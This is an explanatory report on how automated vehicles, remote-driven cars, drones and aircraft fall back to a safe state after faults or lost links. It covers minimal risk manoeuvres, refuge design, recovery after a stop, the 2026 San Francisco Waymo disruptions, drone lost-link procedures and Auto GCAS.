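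If a car with this layout loses its lidar, its radar can still measure the distance and speed of other vehicles, and its cameras can still detect the lane markings. Losing the front camera is worse for the manoeuvre because the car can no longer detect the markings it needs to stay in its lane or change lanes. The driverless taxi from earlier has lost only its forward lidar, so it can probably still reach the shoulder.

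The ADS then discards every manoeuvre that depends on something the car has lost. If the taxi also lost the radar covering the lane to its side and no other sensor covered that area, it could not confirm that the lane was clear.

The Keio researchers compare the remaining options using two measures of how close other vehicles are. *Time to collision* is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. *Time headway* is the gap divided by the speed of the vehicle behind. A car 40 metres back in the next lane and closing at 8 m/s is five seconds from a collision if neither vehicle changes speed. The strategy also generates "virtual objects" for areas that the failed sensors would have covered, so the ADS allows for vehicles it can't detect.

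The researchers tested the strategy in three simulated highway scenarios with combined sensor failures. The strategy reduced the risk of collision and used the remaining sensors to guide the car to a suitable stop. But they defined a failure as a complete loss of data, so the tests don't cover a misaligned lidar that still sends plausible measurements. Their hazard analysis also doesn't estimate how likely each dangerous event is.

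BSI's *Minimal risk events (MRX) for automated vehicles* (2025) advises designers to assess the manoeuvre and the stopping place together and choose the pair with the lowest overall risk. A shoulder on the far side of three fast lanes may be a good place to wait but too dangerous to reach. BSI considers the trigger for the manoeuvre essential to this choice. If a lidar fails, for example, the taxi has time to look for a gap, but if the battery catches fire, it needs to stop and let the passenger out quickly.

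Next, the ADS has to plan and drive the path. *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) describes an earlier method by Yu and Luo for parking a car on the shoulder after it has lost its GPS position, and criticises the method for calculating speed and steering separately. Braking and turning share a tyre's limited grip, so a car that does both at once may slide even if each calculation looks safe by itself.

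During the manoeuvre, the ADS keeps checking the vehicle and the traffic, and switches to a simpler option if another fault occurs. In ISO's sequence, which the Keio researchers describe as conservative, a shoulder stop ranks above an in-lane stop, and the ADS generally does not change to a more complex manoeuvre partway through. Kröger and Brettin mention a proposal for several automated vehicles to perform a "concerted" manoeuvre, in which others could open a gap for the taxi. This depends on communication between vehicles, which may be unavailable when the taxi needs it.

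The consortium wants every vehicle to remain able to make a controlled stop throughout the fallback, which limits how long it can keep driving. If backup power lasts 60 seconds and a stop takes 7.5, the car has to start braking within 52.5 seconds, wherever it is. Stop-and-go traffic can use up that time before the car reaches the shoulder. The consortium asked standards bodies to define when a car should give up on parking and stop in its path, but ISO's principles are general enough that manufacturers still have to settle most of the details.

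Leaving the lane can also be the wrong choice after a crash. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian trapped underneath it while pulling over.

#### When a driver intervenes

In a level 3 car, the person in the driver's seat may take over during the manoeuvre. *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (Karakaya, 2024) reports four studies of this transition. Drivers often preferred a different manoeuvre from the one the car performed, which was the main reason they intervened. Helping drivers take account of traffic in neighbouring lanes could reduce the risk of collision in some circumstances.

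*Alternative options for dealing with automation failures* reports an experiment in which the automation failed and either the driver took over or the car stopped itself. Manual takeover led to shorter times to collision and felt less safe to participants, especially in urgent situations. This supports letting the car finish its stop, at least if its sensors still work. But a driver may see a hazard that the damaged car has missed, so blocking every intervention would also be risky.

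### Stopping in lane or driving to a refuge

The taxi could stop in its lane and wait 20 minutes for a field crew. Or it could drive one kilometre to a refuge at 15 m/s, which takes 67 seconds. Let *s* be the risk of harm during each second stopped in the lane, and *d* the risk during each second of driving with the fault. Stopping then carries a total risk of 1,200*s* and driving a total of 67*d*. The two are equal when

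*d*/*s* = 1,200 / 67 ≈ 18.

Driving on to the refuge is better than stopping in the lane unless each second of driving is more than about 18 times as dangerous as a second stopped in the lane. This comparison ignores the risk at the refuge itself.

The result depends heavily on the length of the wait. If a remote assistant could get the taxi moving again in two minutes, the threshold would fall from 18 to 1.8. An ADS therefore needs a realistic estimate of how soon help will come, and that estimate is least reliable when many cars need help at once.

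The sum can also include the refuge's risk and the chance of a second fault. Suppose that waiting in the refuge takes just as long but is a quarter as dangerous per second, and that there is a one-in-ten chance of the taxi breaking down in a lane on the way. The threshold is then roughly

18 × (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.1) ≈ 12.

Even this version treats the risk as constant. A stopped car may be in most danger during the first minute, before a queue forms behind it or police close the lane. Much of the danger of driving on may come from a single lane change. The sum also counts every harm equally, although a lorry hitting a stationary car at motorway speed is likely to do more damage than a scrape at the refuge entrance. It leaves out the harm a stopped car might cause by delaying an ambulance. *d* is also difficult to measure, because a manufacturer would need extensive driving experience with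 each type of fault.

### Building places to stop

The taxi can choose a refuge only if road builders have provided one. *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles* (García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues, 2026) uses BSI's ranking of stopping places by risk. Designated parking areas carry the least risk, followed by lay-bys, hard shoulders, soft shoulders, side roads, and bus or cycle lanes. A stop that completely blocks a traffic lane carries the most risk.

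The researchers compare the hard shoulder with two purpose-built alternatives. An *emergency refuge lane* lies beyond the hard shoulder and has room for several cars parked in a line. Some English motorways have similar emergency areas, but each holds only one vehicle. A *safe harbour* is a parking area away from the main carriageway, often on unused land beside the ramps of an interchange. It has more spaces and is less exposed to traffic, but a damaged car may be unable to drive that far.

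To work out the dimensions of a refuge lane, García and colleagues had three drivers pull in behind a parked car from 10, 20 and 30 km/h. Each drove their own car and made ten stops from each speed, 90 in all. The researchers measured the stopping time, the deceleration, the gap to the parked car and the distance from the edge of the lane. But the drivers were human and their cars had no faults, so an ADS with damaged sensors might need more room.

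The researchers assume that a failing automated car will approach the refuge at no more than 30 km/h, along the hard shoulder if possible. At that speed, the taxi's one-kilometre drive takes 120 seconds, and the threshold in the simple sum falls from 18 to 10. The drive might still be the better choice, since traffic on the shoulder is usually light, but a broken-down van could block the way.

Refuge areas also have limited capacity. A snowstorm can put every automated car on a motorway outside its ODD at the same time, and a refuge lane with five spaces would soon be full. The ADS would need to check whether a space was free before driving there. García and colleagues expect the requirements for these areas to depend on how many automated vehicles are on the road and on the limits of their ODDs.

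### Backup hardware and independent monitors

The choice of manoeuvre determines what backup equipment a car needs. To stop from 120 km/h at 4 m/s², it needs working brakes and a brake controller for at least 8.3 seconds. To drive to the refuge, it also needs steering, sensing and computing for over a minute. The consortium wants the car to remain stationary once it has stopped, even without power, which a mechanically locking parking brake can achieve.

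A duplicate component is useful only if it survives whatever disables the original. Two computers that share a power supply can fail together, and an insect swarm can cover two identical cameras. Designers can reduce this risk by using separate power supplies and different kinds of sensor. If two sensors give conflicting distances, the ADS may be unable to determine which is wrong, but a third sensor can break the tie. The consortium recommends a controlled stop in place when there is a large-scale conflict among redundant sensors.

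Engineers disagree about whether the fallback function should be part of the ADS. ISO treats the minimal risk manoeuvre as a function within the ADS, so it can use the ADS's sensors, maps and planning software. But if the ADS itself fails, the car has only its simpler failure mitigation strategy, a controlled stop in its path. Ackermann (2023) used a system separate from the ADS. A separate system with its own sensors, computer and power could still take the car to the shoulder after the ADS has failed, but it needs extra hardware and a second set of software to test.

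A separate monitor can determine when the ADS should lose some or all of its control. Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe one such architecture and test it on parcel delivery in the laboratory and on a test track. An onboard monitor called a *dependability cage* checks the vehicle's behaviour against safety requirements that engineers wrote during design. For example, a car must not move into the left lane if a vehicle in that lane is approaching from behind and travelling more than 5 m/s faster. A monitor can check this by comparing the two speeds, without information about how the ADS produced its plan.

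The cage also calculates a *safe zone* around the vehicle that must stay free of obstacles. The cage communicates with a remote command centre, where a human safety operator sees live sensor data and can intervene to different degrees. In the researchers' example, a broken-down car partly blocks a motorway lane. The operator temporarily lowers the automated car's speed while it passes, then restores its full autonomy. The researchers call this gradual reduction *graceful degradation*. They explicitly separate the responsibilities of the ADS and the operator so that engineers can formally verify the transfer. Each command centre would cover a section of the road network, and vehicles would switch centres as they moved between sections.

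The architecture is harder to apply to the taxi. A safe zone is useful only if it extends at least as far ahead as the car's braking distance. When braking at 4 m/s², a delivery vehicle travelling at 20 km/h needs less than 4 metres to stop, but a car at 30 m/s needs 112.5 metres. If the monitor relies on the same long-range sensors as the ADS, it will miss the same obstacles. The researchers also assume a fast network with little delay. The vehicle must still be able to stop by itself when the network fails or no operator is free.

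Mishra and Papusha built an onboard fallback controller that takes over from the main planning software when necessary to avoid a collision, without relying on an operator. Some aircraft switch to a simple backup controller in a similar way. They proved mathematically that the controller avoids collisions under stated assumptions about how the vehicle and moving obstacles behave, then tested it in simulations and on a one-fifth-scale vehicle. The proof does not cover a pedestrian whom the sensors fail to detect or who moves in a way the assumptions exclude.

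### When a remote driver loses the link

If a remotely driven car with no ADS loses its connection, all it can do is brake, because nobody is steering. Lane-keeping assistance is not an adequate substitute for the remote driver because its designers relied on a driver to supervise it. Automatic emergency braking responds only to an imminent collision and may not prevent one.

The link-loss simulation mentioned earlier, from *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025), used about 186,000 starting scenes from drone recordings of a straight urban road. In each scene, the car in front lost its link and immediately braked to a standstill, either at 3.41 m/s², which the researchers considered a realistic rate for a human driver, or at half that rate. The driver behind began to respond after a fixed reaction time. The researchers used two models of that driver, one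 that brakes at a constant rate and one that adjusts to the gap, so the results are ranges.

| Reaction time of the driver behind | Collisions when the front car brakes at 3.41 m/s² | Collisions when it brakes at half that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 seconds | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2 seconds | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 seconds | 65–86% | 37–83% |

These figures cover only scenes in which a vehicle is already following, so they are not crash rates per lost connection. Many scenes are successive video frames of the same two vehicles, so there are far fewer than 186,000 independent cases. The 2.5-second reaction time is a cautious value from American road design, and many drivers would respond sooner. The following driver in the main simulation never brakes harder than 3.41 m/s². When the researchers let both vehicles brake at 6.5 m/s² with a one-second reaction time, about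 10 per cent of the scenes still ended in a collision.

Gentler braking prevents many rear-end collisions, but the car travels further without a driver before it stops. From 50 km/h, it stops in 28 metres at the higher braking rate and 57 metres at the lower one. The simulation covers only rear-end collisions, so it leaves out anything the car might hit in the extra 29 metres.

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have proposed a *free corridor* to address the risk of hitting something ahead. The remote driver sees the path the car would follow if the link failed and has to keep it clear. Brettin and colleagues point out that a long corridor may force the driver to go unreasonably slowly, while a short one requires hard braking, which again raises the risk of being hit from behind. A pedestrian hidden behind a parked van could also step into a corridor that looked empty.

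Brettin and colleagues' 2026 proposal defines a separate ODD for remote operation. Areas are currently chosen mostly by network quality, but a vehicle manufacturer can't control mobile masts or how many people are using them. Under the proposal, a remote driver could take a car through roadworks only if the car could complete a minimal risk manoeuvre there without a connection. Poor coverage would then cause more stops, but the vehicle would be designed to make them.

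Unlike ISO, the researchers recommend a dedicated system for this manoeuvre. It would only have to stop the car safely, not drive it through the roadworks, so it might be easier to build than an ADS that could do both. It would still have to recognise workers, barriers and temporary lanes, which may be why the designers excluded roadworks from the ADS's ODD. The researchers accept that their rule limits how far remote driving can extend an automated vehicle's range. They leave open whether to allow exceptions for emergencies, such as rescuing people from a natural disaster.

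The proposal is a concept with a worked example, and the researchers have not tested it on the road. It also depends on the vehicle detecting when it reaches the boundary, since a remote driver could cross it without realising. Germany's rules for remotely driven vehicles already require a function that performs a minimal risk manoeuvre but do not specify its design. If a company cannot build a function that works in roadworks, the proposal would require it to route its vehicles around roadworks or send a driver.

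## Getting a stopped vehicle moving again

A car that has stopped safely may not stay safe, because traffic can build up behind it, other drivers may not see it after dark, and its passengers may need to get out. If the driverless taxi has reached the hard shoulder with its passenger on board and its forward lidar still not working, the fallback rule also has to cover how the taxi leaves.

The passenger needs instructions first. If a car can't continue, Waymo tells riders to stay seated with their seatbelts fastened, although they may get out if they think it best. Support staff contact them when the software detects an interrupted trip. Waymo's advice is reasonable on a city street, but on a motorway shoulder the passenger has to choose between sitting in a car that a lorry could hit and standing near fast traffic.

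### Stay, resume, creep or tow

A stopped car can stay where it is, resume its trip, creep to a better place or leave on a tow truck. Kröger and Brettin, who studied the problem for privately owned cars, expect a remote operator to make this choice in most cases. The operator can work through four steps, and has to return to the first whenever the traffic or the state of the car changes:

1. Is anyone in immediate danger, for example from a battery fire? If so, the operator gets the passengers out and calls the emergency services.
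2. Has the cause of the stop gone, and does the car pass a health check? If so, the car can resume, provided that rejoining the traffic is safer than waiting.
3. If the car can't resume, can it still cover a short distance under control, and is there a better place within reach? If so, it can creep there.
4. If it can't creep either, it stays put until a field crew repairs it, drives it away or tows it.

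| Choice | What the operator needs to know first |
|---|---|
| Stay | How exposed the car is, whom it is blocking, how the passengers are and how long a crew will take |
| Resume | Whether the cause is likely to return, whether the car passes its checks and whether the gap in the traffic is large enough |
| Creep | Which functions still work, whether the route and the new stopping place are clear and whether the data link will last |
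| Tow | Whether a truck can reach the car, whether the parking brake will release and how the passengers will get home |

Whether to move a stopped car depends on where it is. Kröger and Brettin see a strong reason to move one that has stopped in a motorway lane. If a fault caused the stop, the operator should check whether the car can "limp" to the shoulder. The attempt can make things worse, because the connection may drop halfway, the fault may make the car swerve into a faster lane, or the sudden movement may confuse drivers who expected the car to stay still. If the car stopped because it left its operational design domain (ODD) or met something unexpected, the operator should check immediately whether it can continue.

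The hard shoulder is usually the safest place to stop on a motorway. Even a car that has fully recovered may be safer staying there, because it would have to rejoin fast traffic from a standstill. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s², it needs 14 seconds and 196 metres to reach 28 m/s. A vehicle approaching at a steady 28 m/s covers 392 metres in that time, so it has to be at least 196 metres behind when the car pulls out, plus a safety margin. On a street with traffic at 50 km/h, the same calculation gives only 48 metres. On the motorway, the car could use a smaller gap by picking up speed along the shoulder first, if enough of the shoulder is clear.

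Drivers in towns are also more used to stopped cars, so they are better prepared for them. The researchers still want the operator to move a car out of a town traffic lane if it can move safely. Their ranking of the choices by risk is only an illustration, and measured values could change the order. In the United States, Waymo's robotaxis currently face this decision only on slower roads, because the company stopped using freeways after a California ban (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

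### Why the reason for the stop matters

An operator needs to know why a vehicle stopped to confirm that the cause is gone. Kröger and Brettin collected 27 possible reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre from other publications and their own experience, and they don't consider the list complete.

Seventeen of the reasons are driving failures within the ODD. Some involve the car itself, such as a crash, software error, power supply failure or violent interference by a passenger. Others involve the radio connection, which may fail for a long time or drop out briefly in a dead spot. The rest come from the surroundings, such as flash ice, landslides, traffic jams and other people's traffic violations.

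Four reasons arise at the limits of the ODD, including a driver who doesn't take over when the car leaves it and a sensor system that no longer supplies reliable information.

The remaining six are events that the design did not account for. Engineers may have foreseen a hazard but underestimated its size, or conditions may have changed since the last software update.

The evidence needed before the car leaves depends on why it stopped. An operator can confirm from a weather report that heavy rain has passed, but may need a technician to confirm that a power supply is sound. An unexpected event is the hardest to confirm as resolved because no one has written a procedure for checking it.

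The researchers examined five of the 27 reasons in more detail by drawing *scenario trees*. A tree starts with one cause, such as a failed internal power supply, and splits at yes-or-no questions until each branch reaches an end state. For a power failure, the questions might include whether the backup supply has taken over and whether the car can still communicate. Ten questions can produce up to 1,024 branches, so the researchers had to make many assumptions to keep the trees manageable. They drew the trees in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants.

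In most of the cases the researchers examined, the car could start the manoeuvre safely and reach a minimal risk condition. But in some, it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or its own design limits, so nobody would have received a request for help. They therefore ask whether someone should monitor the cars continuously. In many branches of the trees, the car ended up returning temporarily to traffic, sometimes with a partly defective ADS, because the place where it had stopped was too dangerous. The trees don't assign probabilities to the branches, so a manufacturer can't use them to estimate how often any of this would happen.

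### What the remote operator can see

The operator has to understand the situation inside and outside the car, talk to the passengers, confirm that the cause of the stop is gone and plan a way back into traffic. Kröger and Brettin describe German and Swiss rules under which the ADS proposes one or more manoeuvres and the operator approves one. In Germany, the car can also request an alternative from the operator and carry it out if the ADS accepts it. The operator may be responsible for several cars and may have had nothing to do for hours before the request arrives. The researchers therefore consider mistakes likely, though they expect fewer as operators gain experience.

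Even an experienced operator may lack reliable information about a stopped car, because the main source is the car itself, including the sensors whose failure may have caused the stop. The taxi's operator can still see the traffic because the cameras work, but couldn't if mud had covered them. A misaligned radar is more dangerous because it could show the operator a gap in the traffic where there is none. A health check can be unreliable for a similar reason if it runs on the computer it is supposed to test.

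The operator therefore needs at least one source of information that doesn't depend on the suspect equipment. The researchers suggest technical services when the car can't supply the data, and passengers may be able to describe what they see. A fleet company could also use the cameras on another of its cars nearby. If none of these is available, sending someone may be the safest choice, provided the car can wait.

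The operator of a stopped vehicle may have to choose between leaving it in an unacceptably dangerous place and moving it at an unacceptable risk. This choice could also create legal problems. In such cases, Kröger and Brettin question whether the vehicle should have been driving there. They suggest limiting the operational design domain (ODD) to places where a minimal risk manoeuvre can end at an acceptable level of risk. This would spare the operator the choice, but it could rule out long stretches of motorway without a shoulder.

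### How far the car could recover by itself

Kröger and Brettin think a more capable ADS could take over much of the operator's work by running most of the health check, planning its own departure and carrying out the plan. It would need better sensors and more backup equipment, preferably of different designs. They cite experience from nuclear power, where adding copies of the same component doesn't make a vital safety system reliable enough, so backup diesel generators of different designs are needed.

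They judge this technically feasible but difficult. It would raise costs, make the ADS more complex and leave some uncertainty, and car owners may not accept it. They expect outside help to remain indispensable at least during the early years of automated cars, and see doing without it as a long-term goal.

Waymo reports that over 96 per cent of its cars' long stops during the December 2025 blackout ended with the car driving on by itself. A car that drove on may have had advice from a remote assistant first, and Waymo says it is not always possible to be certain whether the advice was necessary without an expert review of each stop. The percentage therefore measures how often a car avoided a visit from a field crew, not how often it recovered unaided.

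The rules also differ on whether a car may resume driving by itself. The EU lets the ADS confirm with its own checks that the cause of the stop has gone, but according to Kröger and Brettin, ISO's standard for minimal risk manoeuvres always requires human interaction before the car resumes.

The two main safety standards for road vehicles cover how a vehicle comes to a stop. The EU rules leave the procedure after the stop to the manufacturer's operating manual. None of the regulations or standards that the researchers reviewed specifies how to remove a defective car from the road, or whether a car may drive on after a partial failure, such as the loss of its backup power. Two manufacturers could give their operators opposite instructions for that failure and both comply with the rules.

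The study leaves out fleets, which the researchers expect to bring further difficulties, such as shoulders without room for several stopped cars.

### San Francisco, 4 July 2026

The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo prepared for San Francisco's Independence Day fireworks by sending an employee to the city's emergency operations centre and agreeing to restrict where riders could hail its cars. It also had a team that could take manual control of stuck vehicles. But reports of stalled cars reached the centre more than two hours before the 9:30 pm show. Several of the cars had run out of charge, and tow trucks couldn't reach them through the traffic. Clearing them took two hours, according to a letter from the city's emergency management department.

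Traffic got worse when more than 100,000 people left San Francisco's July 4 celebrations. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymos became stranded and many people lost phone service. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that more than 30 of the cars blocked the event's only parking area for hours. Others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped the city's shuttle buses. Waymo blamed the disruption to its cars on extreme congestion, and later acknowledged that the cars had added to the congestion.

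Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, describes batteries running out as the cars tried to get through the jam. An electric car uses little energy for driving in such traffic, but its computers, sensors and air conditioning keep drawing power. Suppose a robotaxi has 9 kWh left, uses 2.5 kW while stationary and needs 3 kWh to reach a charger. It can wait for

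(9 − 3) / 2.5 = 2.4 hours

before the charger is out of reach. After 3.6 hours the battery is empty and the car can't even pull over. These figures are invented, but jams of two or three hours do happen.

A recovery rule for an electric car needs to set a minimum charge at which the car stops waiting and gets out of the way. The car could save energy by switching off some of its sensors, but it would then have to restart them before checking whether it was safe to move. A power cut makes the problem worse because it can cause a traffic jam and shut down the chargers at the same time.

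A car with a flat battery can't resume driving or creep, and nobody can drive it away manually. The operator has to have it towed or charged on the spot. A parking brake that stays locked without power can make towing harder.

#### Who clears the road

A tow truck has to get through the jam that the stopped car is helping to cause. The order in which a crew moves stopped cars also matters. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, told KQED that when the first Waymo in a line doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights". A crew that starts with the nearest car may free nothing if the car at the front is still stuck.

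Retrieval also takes a lot of labour. If each of the 63 known retrievals during the December blackout had taken 45 minutes, including travel, ten crews would have needed nearly five hours. Some of these retrievals may have been less urgent, since Waymo's count included cars that had already parked out of the way.

When no company crew is nearby, firefighters and police often move the stopped car. According to SFMTA, firefighters first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release control so that a firefighter can drive it. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders moved during the blackout, while city records show at least four incidents. The handover to manual control may have failed on 4 July. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi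 rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes a letter from the mayor about reports that the manual overrides for public safety staff "did not work as designed".

City officials and Waymo agree that first responders have to move disabled cars too often, according to SFCTA's account of the March hearing. Smith argues that these workers are effectively subsidising the companies. Smith and fellow legal scholar Matt Wansley had already called for emergency plans that allow for overwhelmed retrieval crews and lost communications, both of which San Francisco experienced on 4 July.

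#### How long clearance takes

Few clearance times are public. The City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) noted that the city didn't know how many driverless cars had stopped unexpectedly, because the companies did not disclose it. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* has since changed how much detail companies must report about such stops. But Waymo claims confidentiality for its detailed reports, so the city still can't see how long each stop lasted. At the March hearing, Waymo also declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

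The available figures come mostly from city records and the press. For 4 July, Entrepreneur's *Waymo has nearly 4,000 cars on the road* gives a longer delay than the city's letter does, perhaps because its figure is the time people spent in the jam rather than the time needed to remove particular cars.

| Event | What took the time | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2025 | Waiting for a Waymo field team after the first call about a blocked ambulance | At least 27 minutes | SFMTA |
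| 20 December 2025 | Delay to a public transport vehicle behind a stopped Waymo | 41 minutes | SFMTA |
| 4 July 2026 | Clearing cars with flat batteries | 2 hours | The Star |
| 4 July 2026 | Longest reported waits behind robotaxis | Over 3 hours | Entrepreneur |

People noticed these delays on two very bad days, so they are weak evidence about ordinary breakdowns. Long delays still affect the choice of manoeuvre. The earlier comparison between stopping in lane and driving on to a refuge assumed that a crew would arrive in 20 minutes. With that wait, driving on is the better choice unless each second of driving is more than 18 times as dangerous as a second stopped in the lane. With a two-hour wait, the threshold rises to about 107 times.

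## How drones, aircraft, trains and ships cope without their operator

The designers of drones, aircraft, trains and ships all had to decide what state is safe when the operator doesn't respond, and they have chosen different fallbacks. A stopped car can wait hours for a tow truck, even if the wait is dangerous, but an aeroplane with an unconscious pilot has to keep flying or land.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that ground vehicles and aircraft that take off vertically can stop in a safe place. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so its nearest equivalent is to circle in clear air. A spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit.

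| Machine | Usual response to a silent operator | What limits the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Drone with rotors | Hover, then fly home or land | Battery |
| Drone with fixed wings | Circle, then fly home | Fuel or battery |
| Light aircraft with autoland | Land at a suitable airport | Fuel, until it lands |
| Train | Brake to a stop on the track | Passengers' need to get out |
| Ship | Slow down, hold position or anchor | Weather, shallow water and other ships |

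### Drones that lose their radio link

A remote pilot controls a drone over a radio link. If that link fails, which engineers call *lost link*, the drone follows a lost-link procedure that the operator loaded before take-off.

When a drone loses its link to the operator, it usually starts a timer first, because most interruptions are brief. A drone flying at 15 m/s covers 75 metres in five seconds, which rarely matters in open sky. When the timer runs out, the drone hovers or circles while it tries to reconnect. Some drones also climb, since hills and buildings are less likely to block the signal higher up. If the link doesn't return, the drone flies home along a programmed route or lands at a site the operator chose beforehand. As a last resort, it may land where it is, or cut its motors and release a parachute.

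The battery limits how long the drone can hold. Suppose a drone is 6 km from home and flies at 15 m/s into a headwind of 5 m/s, so the return takes 600 seconds. If the battery will last another 900 seconds and the operator wants 120 seconds in reserve, the drone can hold for at most 180 seconds. A fixed 300-second hold would use up the whole reserve.

Air traffic controllers need to know the procedure in advance because they keep aircraft apart by predicting where each one will go. After a lost link, the remote pilot may still answer the telephone but can't turn the drone, so controllers have to move other aircraft instead. In the United States, a drone with a transponder, a device that identifies aircraft to controllers, can transmit the code 7400 to signal a lost link. The code doesn't include a route, so controllers can clear the right airspace only if they already know how long the drone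 will hold, where it will turn and how high it will fly.

#### Two procedures that failed

In April 2006, a Predator B drone on border patrol crashed near Nogales, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the pilot's console had locked up, and the pilot switched to a second console without first matching its controls to those on the locked one. A lever on the second console was in the position that cuts off fuel, so the engine stopped. The pilot saw the drone losing height, didn't know why, and cut the link to start the lost-link procedure.

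The drone should then have climbed to 15,000 feet and flown a set course until someone regained contact. Without engine power, it could only descend. It had also switched off equipment, including the transponder, to save its battery, so controllers lost its height and identity. The rule was designed for a drone that had lost its link but otherwise still worked.

In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, a helicopter drone, lost its link to its operators during a test flight in Maryland and didn't carry out its programmed return. It flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace around Washington before they regained control. The Navy blamed a software problem.

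#### Rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight

Under the current US rules, known as Part 107, most commercial drones need an individual waiver to fly beyond the operator's sight (CSIS, *Beyond Line of Sight*). In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed Part 108, a framework for routine flights of this kind. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final rule was still under government review on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline.

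The proposal would keep drones at or below 400 feet. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*, operators would also have to assess hazards before each flight and ensure adequate radio coverage, particularly for lost links. The most disputed part would require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones in some airspace. That protects a drone with a lost link only if the other pilot can see it, and a small drone is hard to see from a cockpit. The FAA reopened public comments on this point in January. Ryan adds that the US Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the agency's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

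The European Union sorts drone flights by risk. In the lowest-risk category, "open", the pilot generally has to keep the drone in sight and below 120 metres. Flights beyond the pilot's sight usually fall into the "specific" category, where the operator must either get an authorisation based on a risk assessment or declare that the flight fits a standard scenario. One standard scenario allows flights up to 1 km from the pilot, or 2 km with observers, over a controlled area in a sparsely populated region.

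EU product rules also require several classes of drone to have a predictable way to regain a lost link or, failing that, to end the flight with less danger to others. In the usual risk assessment, the operator marks out the planned flight area, a surrounding volume for contingency manoeuvres and a buffer on the ground in case the drone falls. A lost-link route therefore has to fit inside space the operator has already assessed.

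### Fighters that pull up by themselves

In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, according to Hobbs and colleagues. A cockpit voice warned of the altitude, and an instructor in another aircraft radioed three times for the student to recover. Then the *automatic ground collision avoidance system* (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

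The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, and compares that path with a stored map of terrain heights. If the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page by one of the developers, describes the recovery as a roll to wings level and a 5g pull, started at the last instant. Once the terrain is no longer a threat, the system returns control to the pilot, who can also override it during the manoeuvre.

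The system waits because pilots would switch it off if it interrupted them too often. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they felt they had to. From their responses, the developers set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, after which pilots should not regard an automatic recovery as a nuisance. In a 45-degree dive at 400 knots, an aircraft descends about 220 metres in 1.5 seconds.

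The developers ranked preventing collisions last among their three requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an introduction to an open-source version, explains that the system therefore turns itself off if it cannot verify the data from its orientation sensors. A recovery based on wrong data could fly a healthy aircraft into the ground.

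#### The record of saves

Lockheed Martin credits the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The US Air Force Research Laboratory estimates in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from ground collisions, which account for three-quarters of F-16 pilot fatalities. Aviation Week reports in *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* that the Navy will fit it to two of its jets.

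Deciding what counts as a save takes some judgement. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* reports that the Air Force credits the system with saving three F-22s, while Lockheed Martin accepts only one. In one disputed case, the system sounded a warning and the pilot recovered the aircraft. The Air Force counted it because the disoriented pilot would probably have flown into the water otherwise. The evidence for a save is much stronger in the 2016 F-16 case, because the pilot was unconscious and had not responded to any of the warnings.

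Light aircraft can't climb as steeply as a fighter, so they need different manoeuvres to avoid the ground. They can turn tightly at low speed, so their system chooses between at least three manoeuvres: climbing straight ahead, to the left or to the right. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) describes tests of such a system working through a commercially available autopilot. Over 53 flights and about 61 hours, it produced few nuisance activations and avoided terrain in re-creations of past accidents. The tests also exposed critical deficiencies in the software. Sixty-one hours is too short to measure how often a rare fault occurs, such as one that steers a safe aircraft towards a hill.

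### Emergency autoland

A light aircraft often has only one pilot, and passengers may be unable to fly it. Garmin's Autoland, which regulators first certified in 2020, can land the aircraft without human help. A pilot or passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft or the cabin loses pressure. It chooses an airport, flies there and broadcasts its intentions by radio. Near the runway it lowers the flaps and landing gear, and after landing it brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

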